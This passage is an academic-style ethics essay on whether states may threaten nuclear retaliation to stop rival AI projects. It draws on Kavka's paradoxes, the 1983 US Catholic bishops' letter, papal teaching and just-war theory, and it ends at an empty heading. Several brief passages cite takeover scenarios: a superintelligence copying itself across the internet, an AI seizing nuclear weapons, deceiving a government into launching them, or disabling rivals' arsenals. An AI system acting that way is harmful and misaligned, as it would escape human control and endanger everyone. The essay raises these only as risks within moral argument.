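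Inspectors cannot settle the matter either. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) recalls the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments, not scientific ones, about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A government that enforces a test ban with protests and sanctions can tolerate some uncertainty, but one that enforces a ban on AI with nuclear weapons would need to be almost certain of a violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system there.

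### When A might carry out the threat

Kavka also requires that the retaliation do no more than about as much harm as the offence. If B's system is going to kill everyone, destroying B is plainly the smaller harm. But N's leaders would decide whether to retaliate after the attack, when they could see the harm it had done, whereas A's leaders would have to compare the deaths they would cause with a forecast of the harm from B's system. What A's retaliation would achieve also depends on its timing.

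If A's leaders attack while B is still training the system, force might prevent the harm. As under Lewis's policy, that is a reason to hit the data centre rather than to carry out the threatened punishment. Bombing a city could also serve a purpose if A meant to bomb another unless B stopped, but A would then be killing civilians to put pressure on their government. Either attack might be wrong, but the case doesn't quite fit Kavka's paradox, which requires conclusive reasons against carrying out the threat, because A's leaders might honestly think the reasons for and against were still in balance.

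Suppose instead that B finishes the system and it does no harm. It might become dangerous later, but that would again be a reason to disable the machine. If it is safe, retaliation would kill millions of people over a danger that never materialised. Unlike N, which would be in ruins, A would still be intact and facing other possible builders, so its leaders might want to make an example of B. Yet B's success would be evidence that they had overestimated the danger, which weakens the case for deterring anyone else. One safe system doesn't prove that the next will be safe, so they might still want to deter other builders, but that could hardly justify destroying a country.

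Finally, suppose that B loses control of the system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that a superintelligence could easily copy itself across the internet, and that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. If they are right, retaliation would save nobody. N's retaliation would have kept its attackers from dominating the world, but A's would not have even that benefit, because B's leaders would soon die with everyone else. Most of the people A killed would have died soon anyway, but that does not give A a right to kill them. A strike that might disable the AI, such as the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered, would be different because it would be another attempt at prevention.

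Kavka's paradox is therefore strongest when A threatens to retaliate after the system exists, whether the system has proved safe or escaped control. In making that threat, A would most clearly be resolving in advance to do something it knew to be wrong.

The threat also depends on the less defensible of these two cases. Leaders who expect the system to kill them already have no reason to build it, so A's threat would not deter them any further. If B's leaders go ahead, they probably think the system will be safe. If they put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, for example, A's threat matters to them only in the other 99 per cent of cases, where the system works and A attacks them anyway. To deter them, A must convince them that it would destroy a country whose AI had harmed nobody.

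A might not even be able to retaliate once B had succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a superintelligence could disable other countries' nuclear forces, which would protect B from punishment. Delaney doubts this, because governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed even a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation. But an article in Lawfare argues that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to threaten a strike. So if A's leaders merely feared losing their nuclear forces, they might fire before B had finished. They would be killing people for an offence that B had not yet committed and might still have abandoned.

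### Whether the builder commits an unjust offence

In Kavka's paradox, the offence being deterred must be unjust as well as harmful, and his moral assumption about very high stakes applies only when people will probably suffer serious injustice. A surprise nuclear attack qualifies, but most people don't think training a computer system wrongs anyone. Wildeford and Delaney note that the world regards AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that either might still risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

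The best argument that building the system is unjust is that it puts people at risk. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun does not fire. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at about one in ten. They also cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. It makes sense to require both, because people can object to a risk that others impose on them without their consent, even if experts think the risk is small. Agreement from B's own public would not be enough, since the system would endanger everyone else too.

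The strength of this argument depends on why B is building. A reckless builder knows of the danger and accepts it for profit or power. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Some developers openly acknowledge the danger. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, collects estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, including 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gunitsky warns that such figures express personal confidence and are not odds like those of a lottery. But they matter for blame, because a builder who believes such a figure can't claim to think the work is harmless. That builder would need a different defence, perhaps that someone more careless would otherwise build the system first.

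Another builder might sincerely believe that its system is safe. If it is careful and its belief is reasonable, its actions are hard to call an unjust offence, even if it turns out to be wrong. Retaliation would also be harder to defend, since not even its leaders would deserve punishment. But sincere developers can still endanger everyone else. If many developers honestly judge whether a system is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Similarly, if each nuclear power judges the danger for itself, the one that most overestimates it will probably be the first to threaten war, so A's alarm is weak evidence that A is right.

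A third builder might race because it fears that a rival will otherwise finish first and dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on that fear. They score the outcomes of a race between two states, stressing that only the order of the scores matters:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scoring, racing gains a state nothing if its rival holds back, because a race is so dangerous and victory may not bring dominance. Racing helps only if the rival is also racing. Those who favour racing would score an unopposed victory at 4 and a race between both states at 2, which makes racing better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no rival is certain to race, and that starting to race makes the rival more likely to do so. *A Game-Theory Basis for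 US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

If B could offer to stop on the condition that A does too, fear is a weaker excuse than it seems. Fear would also only excuse B's conduct, not justify it, since a person who endangers strangers out of fear still wrongs them, though we may blame him less. But if A is also racing, it has helped create the fear that drives B, and its complaint against B is much weaker. A would have to stop its own project before it could fairly demand that B stop.

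The reckless builder therefore fits Kavka's definition best, and the frightened builder fits it fairly well if A has offered to stop. The sincere builder may not fit it at all, in which case Kavka's assumption would not permit A to form the intention to retaliate. A defender could extend the assumption to disasters that involve no injustice, but would then be asking people to accept more than Kavka did. A may also be unable to tell which kind of builder it faces, since a reckless government would say its system was safe.

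### The protective nuclear threat

B may make its own nuclear threat by promising to answer any attack on its AI facilities with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option for the United States, which would harden its data centres, hide its progress and commit in advance to "massive retaliation" if anyone sabotaged its AI. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than sabotage without clear red lines. Delaney lists a commitment to severe retaliation among the policies that might suit people who would rather the United States won the race than submitted to sabotage. Neither proposal mentions nuclear weapons, though Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

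A protective threat is more likely to work than a punishment threat. B asks other countries only not to attack, and a missile strike on a data centre is easy to see and trace. A cyberattack is harder to trace, so the threat would be weaker against quiet sabotage. The threat would also seem less strange, because governments have long promised to retaliate for attacks on their territory.

The threat fits Kavka's paradox much less well when the harms are compared. A conventional strike on a data centre might kill a few dozen people, while a nuclear reply could kill millions. The strike would kill fewer if B built its data centres in remote places, which Delaney suggests supporters of mutual sabotage should recommend. Kavka excused the intention to do something terrible only where it would prevent something about as terrible, and losing a data centre is far less terrible than a nuclear attack.

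B might reply that it stands to lose much more than a building. If A destroys B's project and carries on with its own, B may end up at A's mercy. This is a serious objection, and it might even make the harms comparable, but it has little force if A has stopped its own work and accepts the limits it is enforcing.

Whether an attack on B would be an unjust offence depends on how dangerous B's AI system is. A robber who shoots at the guard trying to stop him can't plead self-defence, because the guard is entitled to stop him. If B's project threatens everyone's lives, countries that use limited force against it may be in the guard's position. If the project is safe, they are committing aggression, even if they sincerely believe it is dangerous. B's confidence in its own engineers isn't enough to settle whether the project is safe for the people it would put at risk.

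B could also avoid threatening anyone by letting foreign inspectors see what AI systems it is building and how it controls them, which might remove the reason for an attack. Daley warns that every measure that reassures a rival may also reveal valuable secrets. But threatening to kill millions of people to keep those secrets would be very hard to justify.

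## The US Catholic bishops' letter of 1983 and later Church teaching

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), a pastoral letter of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, the US bishops asked the question behind Kavka's paradoxes: "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" They also asked whether it may possess what it may never use. They had to answer these questions for people who paid for nuclear weapons, voted for the governments that owned them and in some cases would have had to fire them.

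In their 1983 letter, the bishops rejected nuclear war, attacks on cities and any first use of nuclear weapons, but they gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance" as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament. Many people remember the letter as a plain condemnation of nuclear arms, an impression left by the Christianity Today headline *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. The limits of the bishops' acceptance matter because someone who wants to threaten nuclear retaliation over AI might hope that it covers such a threat.

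### How the bishops reached their text

A committee of five bishops began work after the conference's general meeting in November 1980. Joseph Bernardin, Archbishop of Chicago, chaired it. Its members ranged from hawkish to openly pacifist, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*. John O'Connor was a rear admiral who had spent 27 years as a Navy chaplain. Thomas Gumbleton had led the American branch of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi. Gumbleton told Catholic News Service, in an interview published by the Catholic Review, that he and O'Connor "were at opposite ends of the spectrum".

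The bishops had already taken several positions on deterrence. In January 1976 Archbishop Peter Gerety told a Senate committee that possessing nuclear weapons might be legitimate as the lesser of two evils, although using them was prohibited. J. Brian Benestad, in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, points out that this strategy requires constant deception, because the Soviet Union would have to keep believing that the United States might fire. In November 1976 the bishops ruled out that kind of bluff as well, declaring it wrong even to threaten civilian populations as part of a strategy of deterrence. In 1979 Cardinal John Krol, speaking for the bishops, told the Senate that the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons was wrong, but that the bishops could tolerate possession while negotiations moved towards abolition.

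The second draft of the letter, in November 1982, repeated that the declared intent was wrong, but the final text left this out. The bishops kept a rule against intending to kill the innocent without deciding whether American deterrence broke it. The theologian Richard McCormick slightly overstated this in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention* when he wrote that they had accepted the deterrent without addressing the question of intention at all.

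Outsiders also influenced the text. In January 1983 Pope John Paul II advised the committee to separate official Church teaching from its practical application. Reagan's officials persuaded the bishops to acknowledge the administration's interest in arms control and its opposition to targeting civilians. They had less success with the letter's demand to "halt" new nuclear weapons. The third draft softened this to "curb", but the bishops restored "halt" when they met in Chicago. On 3 May they adopted the letter by 238 votes to 9.

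Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, a paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, was one of the letter's fiercest opponents. Christianity Today quotes him as saying that such arguments would have prevented the Allies from attacking German cities and let the Nazis win. The bishops' principles condemn deliberately destroying a city by any means, so Hannan was objecting to the principles themselves, not only to what they implied about nuclear weapons.

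Different parts of the letter carry different authority. In paragraphs 9 and 10, the bishops describe non-combatant immunity and proportionality as universally binding. Their applications of these principles to particular policies don't bind a Catholic's conscience, though Catholics should take them seriously. The bishops give their treatment of the first use of nuclear weapons as an example of such an application.

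### What the bishops forbade

The bishops began by stating, in paragraph 147, that no one may ever use nuclear weapons to destroy population centres or other mainly civilian targets. In paragraph 148, they extended this prohibition to retaliation after an enemy has struck one's own cities. They added that no Christian may rightly obey an order deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants, a rule that applies directly to the missile crews Kenny worried about.

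In paragraphs 150 to 153 the bishops rejected first use. They could not see any situation that would justify deliberately starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", and they wanted states to resist non-nuclear attacks by non-nuclear means. They feared escalation because expert witnesses had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control, use more weapons and widen their targets. NATO's policy at the time was to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops urged NATO to move quickly to a promise of no first use, but recognised that it would need time to build other defences.

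The bishops were less definite about limited retaliation for a nuclear attack. They asked whether leaders would know enough about what was happening to keep an exchange limited, whether computers would work properly, and whether even a "limited" war would kill millions. They would remain highly sceptical until these questions were answered. They put the burden of proof on those who believed a nuclear exchange could be kept limited, but they did not say that every conceivable act of retaliation would be wrong.

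Paragraph 178 forbids anyone to intend to kill innocent people, even to deter a nuclear war. In their broader summary, the bishops forbid any deterrence strategy that includes an intention to use nuclear weapons in a way that would violate discrimination or proportionality. This is the Wrongful Intentions Principle applied to nuclear war, and it conflicts with Kavka's first paradox. Kavka thought it could be right to form an intention because of its good effects, while the bishops required people to refuse to intend evil even to save their own lives.

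American officials had assured the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". The bishops accepted that this assurance addressed the rule against intending civilian deaths, but found it insufficient. In paragraph 180 they reported that the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets in Moscow and 40,000 in the Soviet Union as a whole. Sixty nuclear explosions would destroy Moscow even if nobody aimed at its people. Officials admitted that they were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary, and that a large exchange confined to military targets might kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities.

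The bishops therefore also applied the test of proportionality, which counts deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend. In paragraph 182 they judged that a strike on industrial or economic targets in heavily populated areas could be disproportionate because of such deaths alone. Later in the letter they called it perverted to excuse a million "indirect" deaths because the victims happened to live near a militarily significant target.

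### What they accepted

The bishops accepted deterrence only for a narrow purpose. In paragraph 185 they declined to encourage it for anything except stopping nuclear attacks and other acts that "could lead directly to a nuclear exchange". They gave their strictly conditioned acceptance in paragraph 186, adding that deterrence is not an adequate long-term basis for peace. In paragraph 188 they drew three conclusions. If deterrence exists only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, plans to fight and win a long nuclear war are unacceptable. A state should have enough weapons to deter and should not seek superiority. It should also judge every new weapon or doctrine by whether it makes progressive disarmament more or less likely.

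The bishops did not ask the United States to disarm alone. The letter acknowledges that some of their colleagues wanted a stronger challenge to deterrence. They pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and warned that governments might use even conditional acceptance of it to justify building more weapons.

### Does the letter contradict itself?

In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who had worked mainly in the Ministry of Defence, writes that there are only three basic views. The first is that using and possessing nuclear weapons are both always wrong. The second is that some use might be right, and possession therefore can be too. The third is that use is always wrong but possession can be right. Quinlan thought each view faced difficulties that would normally be enough to reject it, but that one of them had to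 be true. He took the bishops to hold the third view. Its defenders have to explain how a weapon can deter anyone if using it is always wrong.

Benestad made a similar complaint about the second draft, in which the bishops called deterrence sinful but tolerated it. He noted that they relied on a statement in which John Paul II called deterrence "morally acceptable" and never called it wrong. Krol had respectfully suggested that "tolerable" would be more precise than "acceptable." According to McCormick, Germain Grisez held that the traditional idea of toleration cannot justify one's own immoral acts. On this view, Americans can't merely tolerate the threat if it is a wrong that they themselves are committing.

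Several Catholic writers tried to separate deterrence from the wrongful intention to use nuclear weapons. David Hollenbach, who thought that no use of nuclear weapons could be justified, distinguished intending to use them from intending to avoid war. He would judge each policy by whether it made war less likely and arms reductions more likely. Michael Novak located the intention in the weapons system, whose "readiness for use" deters regardless of what any individual privately intends. John Connery argued that merely possessing the weapons requires no express intention to use them.

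McCormick was unconvinced, and compared a conditional threat to a man's plan to commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis. The plan makes him an adulterer morally even if the weather turns out fine. Against Hollenbach, he argued that a good final aim does not cancel the intention behind the means. Against Novak, he argued that people who build and maintain a system designed to be ready for use must themselves be ready to use it. These replies are strong. Novak's version also shares the weakness of a retaliation machine, because somebody still chooses to set up the system.

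A better defence is that the bishops did not completely rule out nuclear retaliation. If some nuclear reply to a nuclear attack might be discriminate and proportionate, a government may keep nuclear weapons and intend to use them only in that way. David Lewis, who defended a similar policy, thought that an enemy's uncertainty about the response would be enough to deter it. On this reading, the bishops held a very cautious form of Quinlan's second view and did not contradict themselves. J. Bryan Hehir approved of the letter's "purposeful ambiguity", but Quinlan thought it unsuitable for a pastoral letter.

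This defence makes the bishops' rules consistent, but it does not fit the arsenal they were judging. McCormick asked why the possibility of a justified strike should permit a country to keep weapons designed for something else. By the bishops' own account, officials were prepared to retaliate on a scale that the bishops considered disproportionate. In their summary, the bishops forbid even intending such a strike. It follows that part of American policy was already unacceptable, but the bishops did not draw that conclusion.

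Joseph O'Hare, the editor of the Jesuit magazine *America*, gave a practical reason for their caution. He thought unilateral disarmament was irresponsible and the existing deterrent was the least dangerous choice available. McCormick saw that this comparison leaves out the difference between the risk of suffering a terrible evil, which comes with disarming, and the risk of committing one, which comes with keeping the deterrent. A strict absolutist won't measure those risks on the same scale.

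### Critics who found the letter too strict

Quinlan would have resolved the contradiction by permitting some nuclear use. He thought the bishops exaggerated the certainty of escalation. The first nuclear explosion might horrify both sides into stopping, and each would have enough protected weapons in reserve that it would not have to fire again immediately. An aggressor who had expected the West to give in might also realise his mistake and call off the war. Quinlan admitted that nobody could guarantee this, and that it was even harder to explain how a final blow heavy enough to deter could be discriminate and proportionate.

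He also doubted that the bishops could excuse deterrence as temporary. Nobody can make humanity forget how to build nuclear weapons, so the need to deter their use might last a very long time. The strategist Colin Gray made a related objection in his 1983 critique of the second draft (republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). Gray argued that people who want to leave a dangerous but working system must show how to reach a better one.

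Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, another attack on the second draft, argued that an unscrupulous enemy could make the American deterrent immoral just by refusing to negotiate. The final text partly answers this objection by requiring a country to be determined to pursue disarmament, which depends on its own conduct rather than its enemy's.

Other critics wanted deterrence to do more. *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, published in Crisis Magazine's *Peace in the World Today*, held that there is a duty to deter all war, and that deterrence requires new thinking about intention, threat and use. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained in The New York Review of Books that slogans such as "Use, Never" would leave a country unable to respond even to a small nuclear attack, when it still had much to save. These critics were thinking about attacks by armed enemies and did not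 propose nuclear threats against dangerous research.

### The letter and a nuclear threat over AI

If state A carried out its threat against B, it would be starting a nuclear war, which the bishops reject in paragraph 150. Even if B's project counted as an attack, as A might claim, it would be a non-nuclear one, and the bishops say that states must resist those by other means. If the project is not an attack, A's position is worse, because the bishops hold that offensive war of any kind is unjustifiable.

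Paragraph 185 excludes the threat for a second reason. The bishops accepted deterrence only to prevent nuclear war, whereas A's threat would be meant to stop a technology. They gave NATO time to give up its existing policy of first use, but that doesn't help A, which would be introducing a new one. They also opposed proposals that would lower the nuclear threshold. Finally, they accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament, but a threat that enforced a permanent ban on superintelligence would give A a reason to keep its nuclear weapons for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence.

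A defender could argue that some AI projects fall within the words of paragraph 185 because they could lead to a nuclear exchange. An AI system might seize nuclear weapons or trick a government into launching them. It might also give B a way to disarm A, and A might fire before it lost its missiles, a risk raised in the Lawfare article.

Whether the route is direct is a separate question. Connecting an unreliable AI to the controls of nuclear missiles might well count as direct. Training a powerful system in a data centre is further removed, because a nuclear exchange would also depend on what the system did or on how frightened governments reacted. If "directly" covered anything that might make a nuclear power desperate, it would also cover missile defences and many conventional weapons, and the paragraph would limit very little. Even if A established a direct route, it would have shown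 only that its purpose was permissible. It would still be threatening first use and intending to kill the people of B.

The defender might instead argue that the bishops wrote the letter because they believed nuclear war threatened the existence of the planet, so if an AI catastrophe threatens the same thing, perhaps they should have allowed an exception for it. But they already believed the planet's existence was at stake when they ruled out intending to kill the innocent. Although they did not ask what to do if only such an intention could prevent human extinction, nothing in their rule suggests that a large enough danger would suspend it.

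The letter's ban on first use rests on the danger of escalation. It is a judgment about particular circumstances, so it has less authority than the letter's binding principles. A Catholic could respectfully argue for a nuclear strike on the project, on the grounds that the bishops had never imagined a machine that might kill everyone and that a single small nuclear explosion at a remote data centre would be worth the risk. This argument would be hard to make if a conventional bomb could stop the project, but the binding principles do not plainly exclude it.

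The punishment threat cannot be defended in the same way. Killing B's civilians to punish B's government violates non-combatant immunity, which the bishops say binds everyone. A could promise to hit only B's military bases, but once B had completed its system, those strikes would not prevent the danger that prompted them, so it would be very difficult to call the resulting civilian deaths proportionate.

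Even Quinlan's more permissive view does little to support A's threat. He hoped that a nuclear war might stop early because the West would be defending its vital interests against an aggressor who had less at stake. In a confrontation over AI, A might believe that B's system threatened human survival, while B might believe that stopping would leave it at A's mercy, so neither would have an obvious reason to expect the other to give way.

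The letter also rules out a protective nuclear threat by B, because B would be threatening to answer a non-nuclear attack with a nuclear one. A conventional airstrike by A would not break the ban on first use, but the bishops warned that a large conventional war could turn nuclear through accident or miscalculation. They would presumably want A to consider that danger before bombing anything in a country with nuclear weapons.

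### From conditional acceptance to condemnation

The bishops modelled their judgment on John Paul II's. *Nuclear Deterrence. An Ethical Perspective* (Reichberg, Nebel and Giudetti, 2020) collects the main Church texts. In 1963 John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons. Two years later the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities but gave no specific moral verdict on deterrence. In a message to the United Nations on 7 June 1982, John Paul II said that "in current conditions" a deterrence based on balance could still be acceptable, as a step towards disarmament and never as an end in itself.

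The Church's acceptance of nuclear deterrence was a judgment about current conditions, so it could change if they did. Krol had warned in 1979 that if the hope of negotiated disarmament disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. On 10 November 2017 Pope Francis said that both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their "very possession" were to be "firmly condemned".

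Gumbleton, who helped to write the 1983 letter, told McElwee (2017) that it was time to re-evaluate it. The acceptance of deterrence in paragraph 186 is hard to reconcile with what Francis said, but his statement does not prove that the bishops were wrong in 1983. They accepted deterrence on condition that it led towards disarmament, and after 34 years a pope could reasonably conclude that the nuclear powers had not met that condition.

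The Holy See was also among the first states to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons. But Gerard Powers, a specialist in Catholic peacebuilding, told The Catholic Register that the nuclear powers were carrying out their largest modernisation since the Reagan build-up, which the bishops had opposed. He thought the risk of nuclear war was greater than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. He said Pope Francis had called possessing nuclear weapons "morally problematic", which is milder than Francis's own words.

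Francis's position removes the premise A's leaders would need for any argument based on the 1983 letter, that a nuclear deterrent can be legitimate. In 1983 a Catholic could accept that premise and ask whether the deterrent might serve one more purpose. But if A may not threaten nuclear retaliation even to prevent a nuclear attack, it can't claim permission to threaten it over a computer system. Someone who thinks Francis was mistaken, or that disarmament has become too dangerous, can return to the 1983 letter, but its limits still apply.

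### Leo XIV on AI and just war

On 15 May 2026, Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the time of AI. He presented it ten days later alongside AI experts, including a co-founder of Anthropic. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that he called for the "disarming" of AI and warned of new forms of slavery behind its rise. Nobel laureates and Catholic experts had already met in Rome in July 2025 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*.

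Leo recommends resolving conflicts through dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, so his word "disarming" gives little support to using force against AI projects. USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) quotes a passage on war in which he writes that force always has disastrous consequences for civilians. He also calls just-war theory "now outdated", because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. The one exception he keeps is the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

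That judgment is striking because both sides of the argument in 1983 had relied on just-war theory. The bishops used its tests of discrimination, proportionality and reasonable hope of success to condemn most nuclear use, and Quinlan used the same tradition to argue that some use could be justified. The theologian John Langan had urged the bishops to affirm the tradition's central limits on violence. Hehir (1987) traced the moral side of the tradition to Augustine, who held that war could be moral if it had a limited purpose, limited means and a right intention. A Catholic who values those limits may worry that calling the theory outdated discards them along with the excuses for war.

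Leo's stated reason suggests a narrower reading, that he objects to using the theory to approve wars. On this reading, a country defending itself would still have to spare civilians and keep its force proportionate. The dispute is also political. Gulf Today notes that the Trump administration had recently invoked just-war theory, and that Leo had clashed with the White House over the war with Iran and the administration's use of religion to justify conflict.

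Under either reading, the encyclical makes force against AI development harder to justify. Scher and colleagues base their proposed airstrikes on a right of self-defence that would apply before any attack. They could argue that waiting would be fatal, but bombing a country that has attacked nobody is hard to call self-defence in "the strictest sense". A's punishment would be even further from self-defence, because it would come too late to prevent anything.

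## Just-war limits on threatening civilians

Military law contains the just-war rules about civilians, and most secular writers on nuclear weapons accept some version of them, so the rules do not depend on the Church's opinion of just-war theory. They limit what a government may do to civilians in a war. Their implications are less clear for a government that only threatens civilians and hopes never to harm them, as A does with the people of B.

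### Immunity, proportionality and double effect

Non-combatant immunity forbids intentionally attacking civilians. In August 1945, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb to shock Japan into surrendering. Winston Churchill defended the decision by arguing that a few explosions had averted a much greater slaughter, and Truman's advisers expected an invasion to cause as many as a million more American casualties. Even if they were right, the bombing violated non-combatant immunity, because the shock was supposed to come from killing the people of Hiroshima.

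Proportionality applies even when the target is military. Suppose a state destroys a radar station on the edge of a city with a nuclear weapon, killing 300,000 people. The state did not target them, but no radar station is worth that many lives. If the target had been a missile about to destroy a larger city, the same number of deaths might have been proportionate.

The doctrine of double effect explains why the attacker's intention matters. In its usual form, it permits an act with a foreseen bad effect only if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the harm. Neil Francis Delaney's *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* (2006) gives the standard pair of cases. One pilot bombs a weapons store, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Another bombs the same number of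 civilians to demoralise the enemy and, unlike the first, needs their deaths to achieve the goal.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that even the second pilot doesn't need the civilians to die, only to *look* dead. Delaney replies that the pilot chose to make them look dead by killing them, so killing is still his means. A nuclear example by Mark Johnston is harder to answer. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that register whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and he will surrender if they have. The attackers need the explosions to appear on the screens, but the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. Delaney thinks the explosions and the deaths are too close for a rational person to intend one without the other. He admits that nobody has defined "closeness" precisely, which is why he supports the idea only with reservations.

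The vagueness is tolerable in Johnston's case, because hardly anyone could honestly say that they meant to explode a nuclear weapon over a crowd but not to kill the people in it. The same answer applies if A says it would destroy one of B's cities intending only to show that it keeps its word.

### Whether a threat wrongs people it never harms

Until someone fires, an attack on civilians is only a possibility. Kavka observed that deterrent intentions may prevent serious offences "without actually harming anyone", which raises the question of what the threatened civilians could then complain about.

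Paul Ramsey, an American Protestant theologian, thought civilians threatened with nuclear retaliation had a serious complaint. He wrote two books on just war in the 1960s, against the background of nuclear weapons and the debate over deterrence (Providence, 2019). Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads, because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. The scheme works perfectly, but it is an unacceptable way to regulate traffic because it uses the babies as a mere means of restraining the drivers.

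The political philosopher Michael Walzer replied that deterrence differs from ordinary hostage-taking. The babies in the comparison would be terrified and probably traumatised for life, while Soviet and American civilians went to work, raised families and seldom thought about the missiles. Deterrence was easy to live with, he argued, because it did not confine or injure anyone. The psychologist Erich Fromm had predicted in 1960 that living under constant threat would make people callous and barbaric, but Walzer saw no evidence that it had.

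Walzer still thought it immoral. In one respect he found Ramsey's example too mild, since nobody in it is prepared to kill a baby on purpose. He suggested comparing deterrence to a police force that prevents murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. We would not admire those officers even if they never had to kill anyone, because they would have committed themselves to murder. (Walzer allowed that an extreme emergency might excuse such a threat for a time.)

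On this account the fault lies in the people who make the threat, and it remains unclear whether they have wronged the people they threaten. The philosopher Steven Lee gives a reason to think they have, describing nuclear deterrence as a form of hostage-holding. Hostage-holders put one person at risk, without that person's consent, to control someone else. This doesn't require captivity, because kidnappers confine people to keep them within reach, and missiles can reach people at home.

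Lee's account seems right about simpler cases. Suppose an extortionist hides a bomb under a school, tells the mayor about it, and removes it when the mayor gives in. Even if the children never find out, they have been his hostages, and their parents could rightly say that he wronged them. If the bomb was a dummy, the complaint is weaker, because he used the children without endangering them. A nuclear bluff falls somewhere between the two, because someone else may fire the weapons, deliberately or by accident.

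A cannot easily deny any of this, because its best complaint against B is that B exposes strangers to a risk they never accepted, which wrongs them even if the system turns out to be safe. If that is right, A also wrongs B's civilians by putting them at risk. A can answer that its risk is smaller, or that its threat makes everyone safer on balance. But the school bomber would still have held the children hostage even if he had a good cause.

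A also could not rely on Walzer's point about normal life. Cold War deterrence was easy to ignore because it demanded nothing new from week to week, but A would be demanding that B shut down a project by a certain date. As the date approached, people in B's cities would have strong reason to abandon their jobs and homes, and fleeing would be hardest for the sick and the poor.

### Harming the person who forces the choice

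Some deterrent threats hold no innocent people hostage. For example, a householder who threatens to fight a burglar threatens only the burglar. In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), Daniel Farrell explains why such threats can be just, starting with a principle of self-defence. If someone knowingly and wrongly forces you to choose between harming him and suffering harm yourself, you may justly harm him, provided the harms are roughly proportional.

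The principle can justify more than stopping an attack in progress. Suppose you live where there are no police, and bystanders who see you leave an attack unpunished will be tempted to attack you too. Your attacker has then put you in danger from them as well as from himself, so you may punish him as much as it takes to remove the extra danger.

Farrell argues that a prior threat can justify a little more punishment than the basic principle alone would allow. In one of his cases, you share a desert island with one other person, who attacks you. The basic principle would let you imprison him for six months, but you had warned him that the penalty would be two years, which is about what it would take to deter a second attack. He might object that you put yourself in this bind by making the threat. Farrell answers that if decent people could never enforce their threats, nobody would believe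 them. When somebody has to bear a higher risk, it is fairer to put it on a wrongdoer who was warned than on an innocent person.

Farrell thinks a threat can be justified even when carrying it out is not. If the attacker on the island has a change of heart and will certainly never hurt anyone again, enforcement would protect nobody, so Farrell's argument would not justify it. Farrell thinks it might have been permissible to install an automatic device that would punish the attacker even then, but a person who can still choose whether to punish needs a reason based on the punishment's future effects.

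B's leaders might fall under Farrell's principle if they knowingly endanger everyone. But A would struggle to find a forward-looking reason to punish them, since doing so after the system was complete would save nobody from it.

The principle doesn't cover B's civilians, because they have not forced A to choose anything. Farrell's argument depends on moving risk from innocent people to guilty ones, but a nuclear threat against a country mostly moves it from some innocent people to others. He says in a note that his principles do not justify harming innocent people to deter somebody else. He thinks something else might conceivably justify it in some circumstances, but he doesn't say what.

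### Do B's citizens share responsibility?

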